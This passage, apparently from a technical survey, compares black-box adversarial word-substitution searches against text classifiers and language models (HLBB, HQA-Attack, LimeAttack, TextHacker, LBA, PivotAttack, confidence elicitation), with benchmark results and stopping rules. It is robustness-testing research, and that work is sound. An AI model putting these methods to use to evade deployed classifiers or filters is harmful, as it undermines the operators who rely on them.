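The search ends with four replacements: "screenplay", "elevates", "delightful" and "movie". Undoing any one of them changes the label back to "positive", so the final text is one word away from the decision boundary in four directions. Queries near this text return both labels, so each answer helps the search decide what to do next, whereas nearly all queries near the original text return "positive".

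The result depends on the order of restoration. In this example, each replacement lowers the probability of "positive" by a fixed amount: 0.25 for "comical", 0.20 for "delightful", 0.12 for "cosy", 0.10 for "elevates", 0.08 for "screenplay" and 0.05 for "movie". The label flips when the total drop exceeds 0.40. A right-to-left search restores "film", "charming" and "lifts" and leaves three replacements. The smallest flip needs only two, "comical" and "delightful", but both orders miss it because each restores the original of one of these words early and never replaces it again.

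Checking every combination of the six replacements would find the smallest flip among them, but it could take 62 queries instead of six. With 20 replacements, there are more than a million combinations. Even an exhaustive search would miss any smaller flip that uses a word or synonym absent from the starting text.

### Maheshwary and colleagues' three stages

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, brought this approach to text from research on images. Later papers call their search HLBB or HLGA. It has three stages:

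1. **Find a flip.** Choose 30% of the words at random. Replace them one at a time with a random synonym from the 50 nearest in a counter-fitted embedding, skipping synonyms with a different part of speech. Stop when the label changes.
2. **Restore words.** Test each restoration separately and discard those that lose the flip. Rank the rest by how similar the whole text would be to the original, then make them in that order. Stop at the first one that loses the flip.
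3. **Improve the remaining replacements.** Run a genetic search that uses similarity to the original as its score.

The genetic search described earlier tried to raise the wrong label's probability. Here the text's label has already flipped, so the search uses the classifier's output only to check that each change preserves the flip. A mutation first puts the original word back. If that undoes the flip, it tries the word's synonyms and, among those that preserve the flip, keeps the one that makes the text most similar to the original.

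Maheshwary and colleagues measured what each stage contributed against BERT. The similarity scores come from the Universal Sentence Encoder.

| Stages used | IMDB, words changed | IMDB, similarity | SNLI, words changed | SNLI, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 20.1% | 0.60 | 34.6% | 0.22 |
| First and second | 6.0% | 0.80 | 21.0% | 0.26 |
| First and third | 4.2% | 0.81 | 18.0% | 0.37 |
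| All three | 3.1% | 0.89 | 16.7% | 0.45 |

On the long IMDB reviews, most of the improvement comes from restoring words, and the genetic search ran at least five times slower without this step. On the short SNLI sentences, the final similarity is still low. One of the published flips changes "ski resorts" to "skating resorts". The statement then no longer follows from the first sentence, so the classifier's new label, neutral, is correct.

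The full search lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.0% to 1.1%, while TextFooler, which uses scores, lowered it to 13.6%. But Maheshwary and colleagues set no query budget, and one mutation can take up to 51 queries (one for the original word and 50 for its synonyms), so the result doesn't show that labels are more useful than scores.

### HQA-Attack

*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the random start but changes how the search restores the original words. HLBB ranks the possible restorations once and stops at the first one that undoes the flip. HQA-Attack ranks them again after each restoration. At each step, it chooses the one that gives the highest similarity while preserving the flip, and it stops when no single restoration would preserve it.

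The two rules can give different results on the six replacements in the example. Suppose the similarity ranking puts "warm" first, followed by "film", "funny", "script", "lifts" and "charming". HLBB's second stage restores "warm" and "film", loses the flip at "funny" and stops with four replacements. HQA-Attack skips "funny", restores "script" and "lifts", and ends with "comical" and "delightful", the smallest set of replacements that flips the label. If the remaining words stay in the same order, HQA-Attack takes eight queries, compared with nine for HLBB's second stage. With the left-to-right order, however, HQA-Attack would also end with four replacements.

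For m replaced words, the restoration step can take up to m(m + 1)/2 queries, or 21 for six words, because the search may have to retest every remaining word after each successful restoration.

#### Improving the replacements that remain

Testing all 50 synonyms of every remaining word would use up a small query budget. HQA-Attack tests only some of them. For each word still replaced, it:

1. submits five random synonyms of the original word and keeps the one that gives the highest similarity while preserving the flip (the "transition word")
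2. samples five synonyms of the transition word and calculates how each would change the similarity, which takes no queries
3. combines these changes into a direction in the embedding space
4. chooses a synonym of the original word that lies in roughly that direction from the transition word and preserves the flip.

The direction is a weighted sum:

u = Σ α_j (v_j − v), with α_j = (s_j − s) / Σ |s_l − s|

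Here v is the transition word's vector and s is the similarity it gives, while v_j and s_j are the same quantities for sampled synonym j. The sum in the denominator runs over all the sampled synonyms. Suppose s is 0.80 and there are two samples, with similarities of 0.84 and 0.78. Their weights are 0.04/0.06, or 0.67, and −0.02/0.06, or −0.33, so the direction points towards the first synonym and away from the second.

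Finally, the program goes back to the original text and inserts the improved words one at a time until the label flips, which may not require all of them.

#### The results

With a budget of 1,000 queries against BERT, HQA-Attack changed 11.0% of the words in AG News items, compared with 17.8% for HLBB, and raised similarity from 0.61 to 0.74. On SNLI, similarity rose from 0.36 to 0.54, but the share of words changed fell only from 18.5% to 16.0%. In a sample of 50 short film reviews, ten volunteers gave the correct label to 87.4% of HQA-Attack's rewordings, compared with 82.6% of HLBB's.

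In an experiment on a convolutional classifier, restoring original words mattered far more on long texts than choosing better synonyms. On IMDB, the random start changed 31.0% of the words, while the complete method changed 3.3%. The method changed 17.2% without the restoration step and 3.9% without the guided choice of synonyms. On short film reviews the difference was small, at 12.6% without restoration and 11.7% without guided synonyms.

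The repeated ranking itself helps modestly. When Liu and colleagues added their restoration step to LeapAttack, another label-only search, the share of words changed fell from 12.8% to 12.0% on AG News and from 3.9% to 3.8% on IMDB.

HQA-Attack also gave the highest similarity against two newer models, T5 and DeBERTa, on all five datasets. But it didn't always make the fewest edits. When attacking T5 on questions from Yahoo Answers, it changed 10.4% of the words, while TextHoaxer, a competing method that searches in the embedding space, changed 7.7%.

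### Estimating word importance from labels

Knowing which words the label depends on would let a search concentrate on them. LimeAttack finds these words by applying LIME, the explanation method described earlier, to the original text. LIME masks several words at once, which sometimes changes the label when masking a single word would not. If most of the masked versions that change the label lack the word "charming", that word is probably important.

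For a text of n words, LimeAttack submits n randomly masked versions and fits LIME's linear model to their labels, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. If every masked version returns the same label, the labels give no information about which words matter, and the word ranking is no better than random. The estimate also takes a large share of a small query budget. With a limit of 100 queries, a 215-word review would use them all before the search had tried any replacement.

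LimeAttack then runs a beam search with a width of 10, taking the words in order of importance. Without scores, it can't rank the candidates by their progress towards the boundary, so it uses their similarity to the original. The beam takes about a third of its texts from the most similar, a third from the least similar and a third at random, because always keeping the most similar texts could favour edits that do very little.

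Zhu and colleagues tested both choices on film reviews with BERT and a budget of 1,000 queries. The success rate was 39.3% with the estimated word ranking and 30.1% with a random one. It was 35.8% when the beam kept only the most similar texts, 31.5% when it kept only the least similar, and 32.1% when it kept a random selection.

#### Learning from the search's own history

*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts from an edited text whose label has already flipped. Changing a few words in such a text often restores the original label, so the search can learn which words matter while it reduces the edits.

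The program keeps a table with a weight, initially zero, for every candidate word at every position. Suppose the flipped text contains "quaint" in place of "charming", and the search changes "quaint" to "delightful". If the label stays flipped, "delightful" gains 0.5 and "quaint" loses 1.0. The total for that position falls by 0.5, which marks the position as unimportant, and the search becomes more likely to change the word again or restore the original. If the label reverts, "delightful" loses 0.5 and "quaint" gains 1.0. The total rises, and the search becomes more likely to leave the position alone.

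TextHacker can change up to five words in one step, and all of them receive the same reward or penalty. One step may therefore reward or penalize the wrong word, but repeated steps with different combinations can correct this. TextHacker also keeps a small population of texts that flip the label and combines them, using the weights to choose between their words.

On IMDB with BERT and 2,000 queries, TextHacker succeeded on 81.5% of texts and changed 3.4% of the words. Without the table, the same search succeeded on 79.6% of texts and changed 6.2% of the words, so the table mainly helps the search find smaller edits.

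### Results at stated budgets

The table gives results for BERT, with HLBB as a common reference. In the two tests with an edit limit, a flip counts as a success only if the edits stay below that limit.

| Dataset | Query budget | Edit limit | Search | Success | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100 | 10% | HLBB | 23.0% | 5.8% | 0.99 |
| SST-2 | 100 | 10% | TextHacker | 25.4% | 6.3% | 0.96 |
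| SST-2 | 100 | 10% | LimeAttack | 27.8% | 5.7% | 0.96 |
| IMDB | 1,000 | None stated | HLBB | Over 99% | 5.6% | 0.83 |
| IMDB | 1,000 | None stated | HQA-Attack | Over 99% | 3.6% | 0.89 |
| IMDB | 2,000 | 25% | HLBB | 77.0% | 4.8% | 0.85 |
| IMDB | 2,000 | 25% | TextHacker | 81.5% | 3.4% | 0.82 |

HLBB's success rate on IMDB is over 99% in Liu and colleagues' test but 77.0% in Yu and colleagues' test, even though the second test allowed 2,000 queries instead of 1,000. The rate is probably lower because Yu and colleagues used four synonyms per word instead of 50, and because the 25% limit excludes heavily edited flips. All the searches in Liu and colleagues' test share the same random start, so they have the same success rate by design, and the test can compare only the quality of their flips.

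LimeAttack has the highest success rate at 100 queries, but its lead over the best rival is small. On SST-2, the best rival was LeapAttack, at 26.1%. On AG News with BERT, LimeAttack reached 14.6% and LeapAttack 13.7%. The averages cover five seeds and 1,000 texts, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between seeds, so a lead of one point may not be reliable. The 10% limit on changed words is also strict for short texts, since it allows only one change in a 20-word review.

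Neither TextHacker nor LimeAttack matches HLBB on similarity, because HLBB optimises it directly. TextHacker minimises the number of changed words, which doesn't ensure that the new words are suitable. One of its published flips reads "A gripping films, played with representations that sunt all devaluted and touching", where the original had "performance that are all understated and touching".

Some of these tests used commercial services, with the search seeing only the predicted labels. On Google Cloud, with 350 queries for each of 100 film reviews, HQA-Attack's rephrasings had a similarity of 0.82 to the originals and TextHoaxer's 0.76, though both methods changed about 7% of the words. Yu and colleagues tested TextHacker on Amazon's sentiment service with only 20 reviews. It succeeded on 15 (75%), and the two methods compared with it each succeeded on 13 (65%).

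### Label-only searches from 2026

Restoring words greedily has a weakness. In the ten-word example, once the search has restored "funny", it never tries "comical" again. Guo and colleagues address this in LBA by sampling instead. Their search also starts from a random flip, but it can return to any position where the starting text differed from the original.

At each step, LBA picks one of those positions and proposes a random synonym. It calculates the chance of accepting the proposal by multiplying two quantities. One is based on how often changes at that position have produced flips so far. The other measures quality by combining similarity, the number of edits, grammar and fluency. LBA queries the classifier only on proposals it accepts, so a rejected proposal uses none of the budget, whereas the Metropolis–Hastings search described earlier had to query the classifier to evaluate a proposal.

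Guo and colleagues report better results than earlier label-only searches on four datasets and six models, including BERT, LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o. Problems in the random starting text can still remain in the final text, because the method proposes changes only at positions where the starting text differs from the original.

*PivotAttack* (2026), like LimeAttack, works outwards from the original text instead of using the reversed procedure. It concentrates on "pivot words" and accounts for how words depend on one another. The paper reports higher success rates with fewer queries than the leading label-only searches, on both older classifiers and large language models. Working outwards is especially attractive when one or two changes are enough, because the search avoids making many unnecessary edits and then undoing them.

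*SEP-Attack* (2026) describes HQA-Attack as the state of the art but argues that searches of this kind still need too many queries for practical use. It proposes a transfer-based attack, which relies on flips carrying over from one model to another. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) criticizes existing label-only methods for replacing only individual words and targeting single models. Its own search rewrites whole sentences and targets systems that first retrieve evidence and then judge a claim against it. A word-swapping search may not cover both steps of such a system.

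### Asking a language model for its confidence

A language model used as a classifier may return no probabilities, but it can still output an estimate of its confidence when prompted. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) uses these estimates as a substitute score, so the search can work forwards from the original text, as it would with score access.

For each candidate, the program first prompts the model for 20 guesses at the label for film reviews and news, or six for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. It then uses a second prompt to get the model's confidence in each guess, on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest". Each guess adds one point to its label, plus one to five points for its confidence. A label's score is its share of all the points.

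Suppose there are three guesses: "positive" with the highest confidence, "positive" with medium confidence and "negative" with low confidence. "Positive" gets (1 + 5) + (1 + 3) = 10 points and "negative" gets 1 + 2 = 3. If we leave out a small constant that the method adds, the score for "positive" is 10/13, or 0.77.

The search selects up to five words at random and tries synonyms for each, keeping a replacement if it lowers the correct label's score. To count as successful, a rewording must also have a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 to the original. In one example, the model labelled a review positive, with a score of 0.13 for "negative". Changing "refreshingly" to "blithely" raised that score to 0.33 but didn't change the label, so this edit would have seemed useless if only labels were visible. Then changing "look" to "heed" raised the score to 0.78 and flipped the label. The result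 passed the similarity test, but "a blithely serious heed at young women" is a poor paraphrase of "a refreshingly serious look at young women".

Formento and colleagues compared the method with two label-only searches on two small language models. These are the success rates:

| Model | Dataset | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | SST-2 | 8.4% | 9.7% | 19.7% |
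| Llama 3 8B | AG News | 19.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | StrategyQA | 24.7% | 29.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B | SST-2 | 16.1% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral 7B | AG News | 26.4% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B | StrategyQA | 26.2% | 31.0% | 39.3% |

In successful attacks on Llama 3 with SST-2, stated confidence used an average of 26 queries and SSPAttack used 83. Averaged over all attempts, including failures, stated confidence used more queries than SSPAttack, 22 compared with 11. Query counts don't reflect the work involved in asking for 20 guesses and then their confidence. The complete run took about 17.5 hours with stated confidence, 23 with SSPAttack and 6.5 with TextHoaxer.

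The stated confidence scores don't have to be very accurate to help. Formento and colleagues measured how well the scores separated the two labels, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama 3 got 0.97 on SST-2 but only 0.66 on StrategyQA, yet the attack had its largest lead on StrategyQA. A search needs the scores to respond to small edits of the same text, but measuring how well they separate labels across different texts doesn't test this directly. A tester could check for this response by making edits with a known effect and seeing whether the stated confidence moves in the right direction.

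The method works only if the searcher can ask the model for guesses and its confidence in them, which a service that accepts a text and returns a fixed label doesn't allow. Asking for confidence may also change the model's answer, and in their test Formento and colleagues took the label with the highest combined score as the prediction. Anyone testing a deployed classifier should therefore resubmit each rephrasing that changed the label, using the classifier's normal prompt, and count it only if the label still changes.

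## Comparing search methods on equal terms

The success rates in the sections above come from tests with different texts, replacement words, constraints and query budgets, so they don't show which search method is best. A comparison within a single paper can mislead for the same reason. A new method is often tested with a larger search space or more queries than the methods it is compared with, and either can raise the success rate even if the search itself is no better.

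Yoo and colleagues give two examples of unequal comparisons. The TextFooler paper compared TextFooler with the genetic attack, although the two have different constraints. The paper on Metropolis–Hastings sampling claimed an advantage over the genetic attack without setting comparable constraints on meaning. TextAttack's *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples* advises users not to compare the library's ready-made attacks directly, because their constraints and thresholds differ.

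Unequal comparisons have continued. Fazla and colleagues' beam search had a 98% success rate against a BERT propaganda classifier, compared with 70% for BERT-ATTACK, a greedy search that takes its replacements from BERT. The beam search kept 60 texts at each step, but it also tried 80 replacements per position and could delete words, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 28-point lead comes from the beam.

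### The 2020 benchmark

To separate these influences, Yoo and colleagues ran the same ten searches in each of three search spaces. They attacked two classifiers, BERT and an LSTM, using 1,000 Yelp reviews, 500 short film reviews and 1,000 SNLI pairs, but reported SNLI results only for BERT. This gave five combinations of classifier and dataset, or 15 settings across the three spaces.

The spaces took their replacements from counter-fitted embeddings, HowNet or WordNet, with the similarity constraints described earlier and every similarity threshold set to 0.9. A replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the search couldn't change very common words or change any word twice. The genetic and swarm searches used 60 texts and at most 20 iterations. Yoo and colleagues made these two searches check the constraints after combining texts, which the original versions didn't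 do.

The table gives the results for BERT on Yelp with no query limit. Each cell contains the success rate, followed by the average number of queries.

| Search | Embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Greedy, ranked by gradient | 33.2% (55) | 53.7% (94) | 77.6% (189) |
| Greedy, ranked by placeholder | 33.2% (187) | 55.3% (232) | 92.3% (344) |
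| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Greedy, PWWS ranking | 35.3% (259) | 58.2% (395) | 95.1% (1,300) |
| Full greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam, width 4 | 42.0% (2,857) | 65.9% (5,033) | 95.0% (10,766) |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

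In this comparison, the search space affected the success rate more than the search method did. Beam search with width 8 succeeded on 42.7%, 67.3% or 95.6% of texts depending on the search space, a range of 53 percentage points. Excluding random order and the gradient ranking, which isn't a black-box method, the gap between the best and worst search methods was 7 points with HowNet, 14 with embeddings and 21 with WordNet.

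The method made a bigger difference on some of the shorter texts. These are the results for BERT on film reviews and SNLI:

| Dataset and replacements | Ranked by deletion | Full greedy | Beam, width 8 | Genetic | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, embeddings | 17.0% (29) | 20.6% (35) | 21.8% (175) | 21.8% (516) | 21.8% (2,413) |
| Film reviews, WordNet | 54.0% (40) | 59.4% (69) | 65.8% (303) | 65.6% (1,063) | 65.4% (2,078) |
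| Film reviews, HowNet | 53.6% (59) | 78.6% (214) | 81.2% (632) | 80.0% (1,670) | 82.4% (2,039) |
| SNLI, embeddings | 18.5% (22) | 19.8% (7) | 20.1% (18) | 20.0% (78) | 20.1% (1,248) |
| SNLI, WordNet | 46.7% (30) | 49.6% (19) | 52.6% (49) | 52.2% (250) | 51.9% (975) |
| SNLI, HowNet | 84.8% (47) | 87.3% (77) | 89.4% (125) | 89.0% (477) | 89.1% (398) |

On film reviews with HowNet, beam search with a width of 8 had a flip rate 28 percentage points higher than greedy search with deletion-based ranking. A tester who used only the greedy search would have missed about a third of the flips that beam search could find.

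Across all 15 settings, the swarm beat the width-8 beam by an average of 1.2 points. Nearly all of that advantage came from Yelp, where its lead averaged 2.8 points, compared with 0.1 on the short texts. The swarm used 10.8 times as many queries as the beam across all settings, or 6.3 times as many without one outlier, BERT on SNLI with embeddings. The genetic search did better than the width-8 beam in only one setting and used more queries in 11.

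The methods ranked similarly on the LSTM, but the gaps between them were smaller. On the two review datasets, beam search beat greedy search with deletion ranking by an average of 5 points on the LSTM and 12 on BERT. A comparison on one classifier can therefore overstate or understate how much the choice of search method matters on another.

#### What the query averages leave out

The query averages in both tables cover successful attacks only. A failed search usually uses more queries than a successful one, because it continues until it has no edits left to try. Suppose a search changes the classifier's decision on 90 of 100 texts with 300 queries each and fails on the other ten after 1,500 queries each. The average is 300 queries for the successes but 420 for all the texts. The higher figure is more useful for planning a test, since it includes the failed searches.

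The averages also cover different texts for different methods. A stronger search flips some difficult texts that a weaker one can't, and these raise its average query count. Lee and colleagues correct for this in their test of Bayesian search and PWWS on AG News with BERT. Across all attacked texts, including failures, Bayesian search averaged 217 queries and PWWS 367, as given earlier, so Bayesian search used 41% fewer. On the 262 texts that both searches flipped, the averages were 154 and 311, or 50% fewer.

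#### Text length

A wider search takes far more queries on long texts. The next table compares the width-8 beam with greedy search ranked by deletion, using BERT and HowNet. The last column is the beam's additional queries divided by its additional flips, excluding queries from failed attacks.

| Dataset | Gain in success | Queries, as a multiple of ranked greedy | Additional queries per additional flip |
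|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 3.7 points | 54 | about 503,000 |
| Film reviews | 27.6 points | 11 | about 1,700 |
| SNLI | 4.6 points | 2.7 | about 1,600 |

The PWWS ranking is a poor compromise on short texts. In eight of the nine settings with film reviews or SNLI, across both classifiers, it used more queries than full greedy search, and it usually flipped no more texts. It is more useful on Yelp, where it used only about a quarter to a half as many queries as full greedy search and had a higher success rate with HowNet and BERT.

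#### Success at different budgets

Yoo and colleagues also calculated success rates for budgets of up to 20,000 queries per text on Yelp and 3,000 on the other datasets. Their results suggest that the best search method may depend on the budget. On both review datasets, the ranked searches flipped many texts within the first few queries, but full greedy and beam search overtook them as the budget grew. The genetic and swarm searches lagged behind.

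At the smallest budgets, random order did better than ranking by deletion or placeholder, because it needs no queries for a ranking. On SNLI, ranking often used more queries than it saved. With embeddings, few words have any permitted replacement, so full greedy search needed an average of 7 queries per success, while ranking by deletion needed 22.

#### Quality of the flips

To compare quality, Yoo and colleagues used only texts that every search had flipped. They measured the share of words changed, similarity according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, and the rise in perplexity. Perplexity is a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a text, so a large rise suggests less natural wording. These are the results for BERT on Yelp with HowNet:

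| Search | Words changed | Similarity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, width 8 | 2.4% | 0.947 | 21% |
| Full greedy | 2.5% | 0.945 | 23% |
| Greedy, PWWS ranking | 3.1% | 0.940 | 28% |
| Genetic | 4.2% | 0.928 | 43% |
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 5.1% | 0.919 | 46% |
| Swarm | 6.1% | 0.913 | 62% |

Swarm search had the highest success rate on Yelp but changed two and a half times as many words as beam search. Full greedy search nearly matched beam search in quality with less than a fifth of the queries. Texts that every method can flip are probably easier than average, so these figures are less informative about difficult texts.

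### Does the search method matter at all?

A year later, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) argued in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that the benchmark was a poor test of search. They had tried to improve on its results with a method that estimates a promising direction in the embedding space, but much simpler methods did almost as well.

The simplest baseline visits the words once in random order. At each word it tries one random permitted replacement and keeps it if the score improves. One variant instead tries the replacement closest to the original word in the embedding space, and another tries the farthest. A third variant, continued sampling, goes through the text repeatedly until the label flips or the budget runs out, and may change the same word more than once.

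Berger and colleagues tested BERT on film reviews and SNLI, using only the embedding replacements. They ran the searches with the benchmark's thresholds of 0.9, with thresholds of 0.7 and with no constraints. These are the success rates and average queries for film reviews:

| Search | Thresholds of 0.9 | Thresholds of 0.7 | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest replacement | 11.1% (5) | 27.0% (9) | 55.5% (13) |
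| Random replacement | 11.5% (5) | 33.6% (9) | 68.3% (12) |
| Farthest replacement | 12.3% (5) | 36.1% (8) | 78.3% (11) |
| Continued sampling | 17.3% (15) | 63.9% (18) | 98.7% (16) |
| Greedy, random order | 16.8% (13) | 76.7% (55) | 99.6% (173) |
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 17.0% (30) | 78.8% (68) | 99.8% (148) |
| Full greedy | 20.6% (35) | 84.6% (209) | 100% (1,112) |
| Beam, width 8 | 21.8% (175) | 90.2% (933) | 100% (2,504) |

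The criticism is convincing at a minimum cosine of 0.9. Continued sampling matched greedy search ranked by deletion and came within five points of beam search, with about a twelfth of beam search's queries. This is probably because there was so little to search. An average word in this embedding has only 0.72 neighbours with a cosine of at least 0.9, and words with at least one such neighbour average just 2.63. The other constraints remove some of those.

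Without constraints, the task is too easy for success rates to separate the methods. Continued sampling flipped the classifier's decision on nearly every text, but it changed 37.5% of the words, compared with 8.9% for beam search. Many of its rewordings may no longer keep the original meaning.

The results at 0.7, which Berger and colleagues put in an appendix, weaken the general claim that simple heuristics are enough. On film reviews, the beam beat continued sampling by 26 points, even though only continued sampling could change a word twice. On SNLI the gap was much smaller, at 90.1% against 84.5%. Search matters when the constraints leave enough candidates to choose from but don't make nearly every text easy to flip.

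The same column also helps show which part of the search matters. Random replacement and greedy search in random order both visit each word once, but greedy search tests every permitted replacement and keeps the best, which raised the success rate from 33.6% to 76.7%. Ranking the words by deletion added only two more percentage points.

These results also isolate the effect of the thresholds, which the 2020 benchmark couldn't do because its three search spaces differed in several ways. With the same replacement source and width-8 beam, lowering the thresholds from 0.9 to 0.7 raised the success rate on film reviews from 21.8% to 90.2%. A success rate is therefore very hard to interpret when its thresholds aren't reported.

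Berger and colleagues didn't test HowNet replacements or long reviews, so their criticism doesn't cover the whole benchmark. When Yoo and colleagues tested HowNet replacements on film reviews, beam search flipped the classifier's decision on 81.2% of texts and greedy search in random order flipped it on 48.8%, which suggests that search is useful in that setting.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

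Guo and colleagues compared label-only searches at equal query budgets, which included the queries used to find the starting flip. As in Liu and colleagues' test, the searches shared a random start, so they differ only in the quality of their flips. On Yelp with BERT and 200 queries, LBA changed 8.2% of the words and the next-best method, TextHoaxer, changed 17.2%. With 600 queries, the figures were 6.6% and 11.3%. On short film reviews with 150 queries, LBA changed 12.1% of the words and HQA-Attack changed 14.4%, with almost identical similarity scores. The choice of method seems to matter most when the texts are long or the budget is small.

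The same experiments include TextFooler, but this comparison is much less fair because TextFooler normally rejects candidates that fail a sentence similarity test, while the random start checks only the individual words. On film reviews with 50 queries, the label-only searches succeeded on 90.7% of texts and TextFooler on 13.7%, even though TextFooler had access to the scores. This result doesn't show that a search does better without scores, since some of the flips were probably changes of meaning. In a sample of 50 film reviews with a 100-query budget, volunteers gave the correct label to only 70.4% of LBA's rewordings.

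*PivotAttack* compares eight label-only searches with a budget of 100 queries. Its own method first looks for a small group of words that keeps the label stable while the others are masked, then replaces words in that group. Against BERT, it succeeded on 47.5% of film reviews, compared with 41.3% for the best rival. But it tied with that rival on Yelp, at 9.7%, and did worse on Amazon reviews, at 15.5% compared with 16.3%. Against Gemma 3, a more recent language model, it led the best rival by less than two percentage points on all five datasets.

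Part of PivotAttack's advantage comes from allowing more of the text to change when it has more queries left. When the same researchers fixed the limit at 10% of the words, its success rate against an LSTM fell from 50.6% to 47.2% on film reviews and from 16.8% to 14.4% on Yelp. LimeAttack had reached 48.3% on film reviews and TextHacker 14.5% on Yelp, so PivotAttack no longer led on either dataset.

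Whether the classifier had been trained on the task affected success rates far more than the choice of search method. On Yahoo questions, the eight methods succeeded against Qwen2.5 on 83% to 94% of texts when the model had only instructions, and on 41% to 46% after it was trained on the task.

*JevAdvBench* (2026) compares a single proposal with a full search on the same questions. Its attacks include word edits, reordered evidence, added arguments and inserted commands. A single proposal changed 13.1% of a model's decisions, and the full search changed 43.2%. Attacks that ended within the first 24 queries account for 29.0 of those 43.2 points. For attacks that edited the wording, a single attempt succeeded only 0.8% of the time, so a one-shot test would have missed almost all the successful edits. The full search had a larger budget, chose between candidates and used feedback from the model,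 so the gain doesn't isolate the benefit of a cleverer search.

*Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* compares greedy search with an alternative, using the same texts, similarity measures and thresholds for both. But its attacks target explanations of a classifier's decisions, not the decisions themselves, so its results may not carry over to attacks that change decisions.

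### Choosing a method

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked greedy search for texts longer than a few sentences. For long texts where the number of queries doesn't matter, they suggest beam or swarm search. The table adapts this advice using the later results. Its budgets are rough because the number of queries also depends on how many replacements each word has.

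| Access | Texts | Queries per text | Start with | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | One or two sentences | Up to about 100 | Full greedy | BERT and LSTM, 2020 |
| Scores | One or two sentences | Several hundred | Beam, width 4 or 8 | BERT and LSTM, 2020 |
| Scores | Longer | A few hundred | Greedy, ranked by deletion or placeholder | BERT and LSTM, 2020 |
| Scores | Longer, when ranked greedy misses too many flips | 500 or more | Bayesian search | BERT, LSTM and XLNet, 2022 |
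| Labels only | Any length | About 100 | PivotAttack or LimeAttack | BERT, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, 2026 |
| Labels only | Any length | Several hundred | Random start, then LBA | Mainly BERT, 2026 |

Lee and colleagues tested Bayesian search and swarm search with the same HowNet replacements. On Yelp with BERT, each succeeded on 98.8% of texts, but Bayesian search used an average of 283 queries and swarm search used 86,611. Bayesian search therefore replaces swarm search here. It is harder to implement than ranked greedy search, so there is good reason to try the ranked search first.

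All the advice for score access is based on tests of old models. Some of it should still hold, because query counts for full greedy and beam search grow faster with text length than those for ranked greedy search, whatever the classifier. The differences in success rate are less certain to hold, since they already varied between BERT and the LSTM. The label-only advice has newer evidence, but it comes from researchers testing their own methods, and Guo and colleagues tested large language models only with their smallest budgets.

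In a small pilot, the tester can run ranked greedy search, a width-8 beam and continued sampling on the same 100 texts, with identical replacements, constraints and query budgets. If continued sampling flips nearly as many texts as the beam, a more elaborate search is unlikely to flip many more in the same search space. If the beam flips many more texts than ranked greedy search, relying on greedy search would make the classifier look more robust than it is.

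## Query budgets and stopping rules

Every search needs a rule for when to stop working on a text. Changing this rule can affect the success rate and the kind of flip the search returns, even if the search method and search space stay the same.

According to TextAttack's *Search Methods API Reference*, a search in that library applies edits until it reaches its goal or no edits are left to try. The usual goal is any wrong label, so the search ends as soon as the classifier's label changes. The genetic and swarm searches also stop after 20 iterations unless the user sets a different limit.

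Limiting iterations is different from limiting queries, because one iteration of swarm search can take many more queries than one iteration of genetic search. Relying on defaults is also risky, because the documented values can differ from those in the code. For the library's improved genetic search, the code sets 60 texts and 20 iterations, but the description beside it gives 20 texts and 50 iterations.

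The main rules favour different results, and a search can combine several of them:

| Stop when | Favours | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The label first flips | Few queries and a high success rate | Many flips lie just past the boundary |
| The search has several flips | A flip closer to the original | More queries, perhaps for near-identical flips |
| A flip reaches a required margin | Flips that the classifier is confident about | More queries and fewer successes; needs scores |
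| The score hasn't improved for some time | Fewer queries on hopeless texts | Misses flips that follow a flat stretch |
| The budget is spent | Fair comparisons between methods | Cuts off searches that start slowly |

### Why first flips lie near the boundary

Suppose a search lowers the correct label's probability from 0.90 to 0.76, 0.63, 0.52 and finally 0.44. If there are two labels and the search stops at the first flip, it returns the last text, with a margin of 0.12 (0.56 − 0.44). The previous text was still classified correctly, so its probability was at least 0.50, and only the last edit could lower the probability past that point. An edit that lowers it by 0.08, as this one did, can't take it below 0.42.

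A single edit with a large effect can move the text far past the boundary, as replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" did in the earlier example. Label-only searches that restore original words tend to end close to the boundary; the margin in the earlier ten-word review was only 0.06.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) found evidence of this in *ADDMU*, a paper on detecting adversarial texts. The simplest detector flags a text if the classifier's highest probability is below a threshold, which they set so that the detector wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary texts. It caught 64% of TextFooler's flips against BERT on SST-2 and 95% on AG News, so most of these flips had less confident predictions than about 90% of ordinary texts.

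To get flips farther from the boundary, Yin and colleagues continued each search until the wrong label reached a minimum probability, ε. This also guarantees a minimum margin. If the wrong label has a probability of at least ε, no other label can have more than 1 − ε, so

margin ≥ ε − (1 − ε) = 2ε − 1

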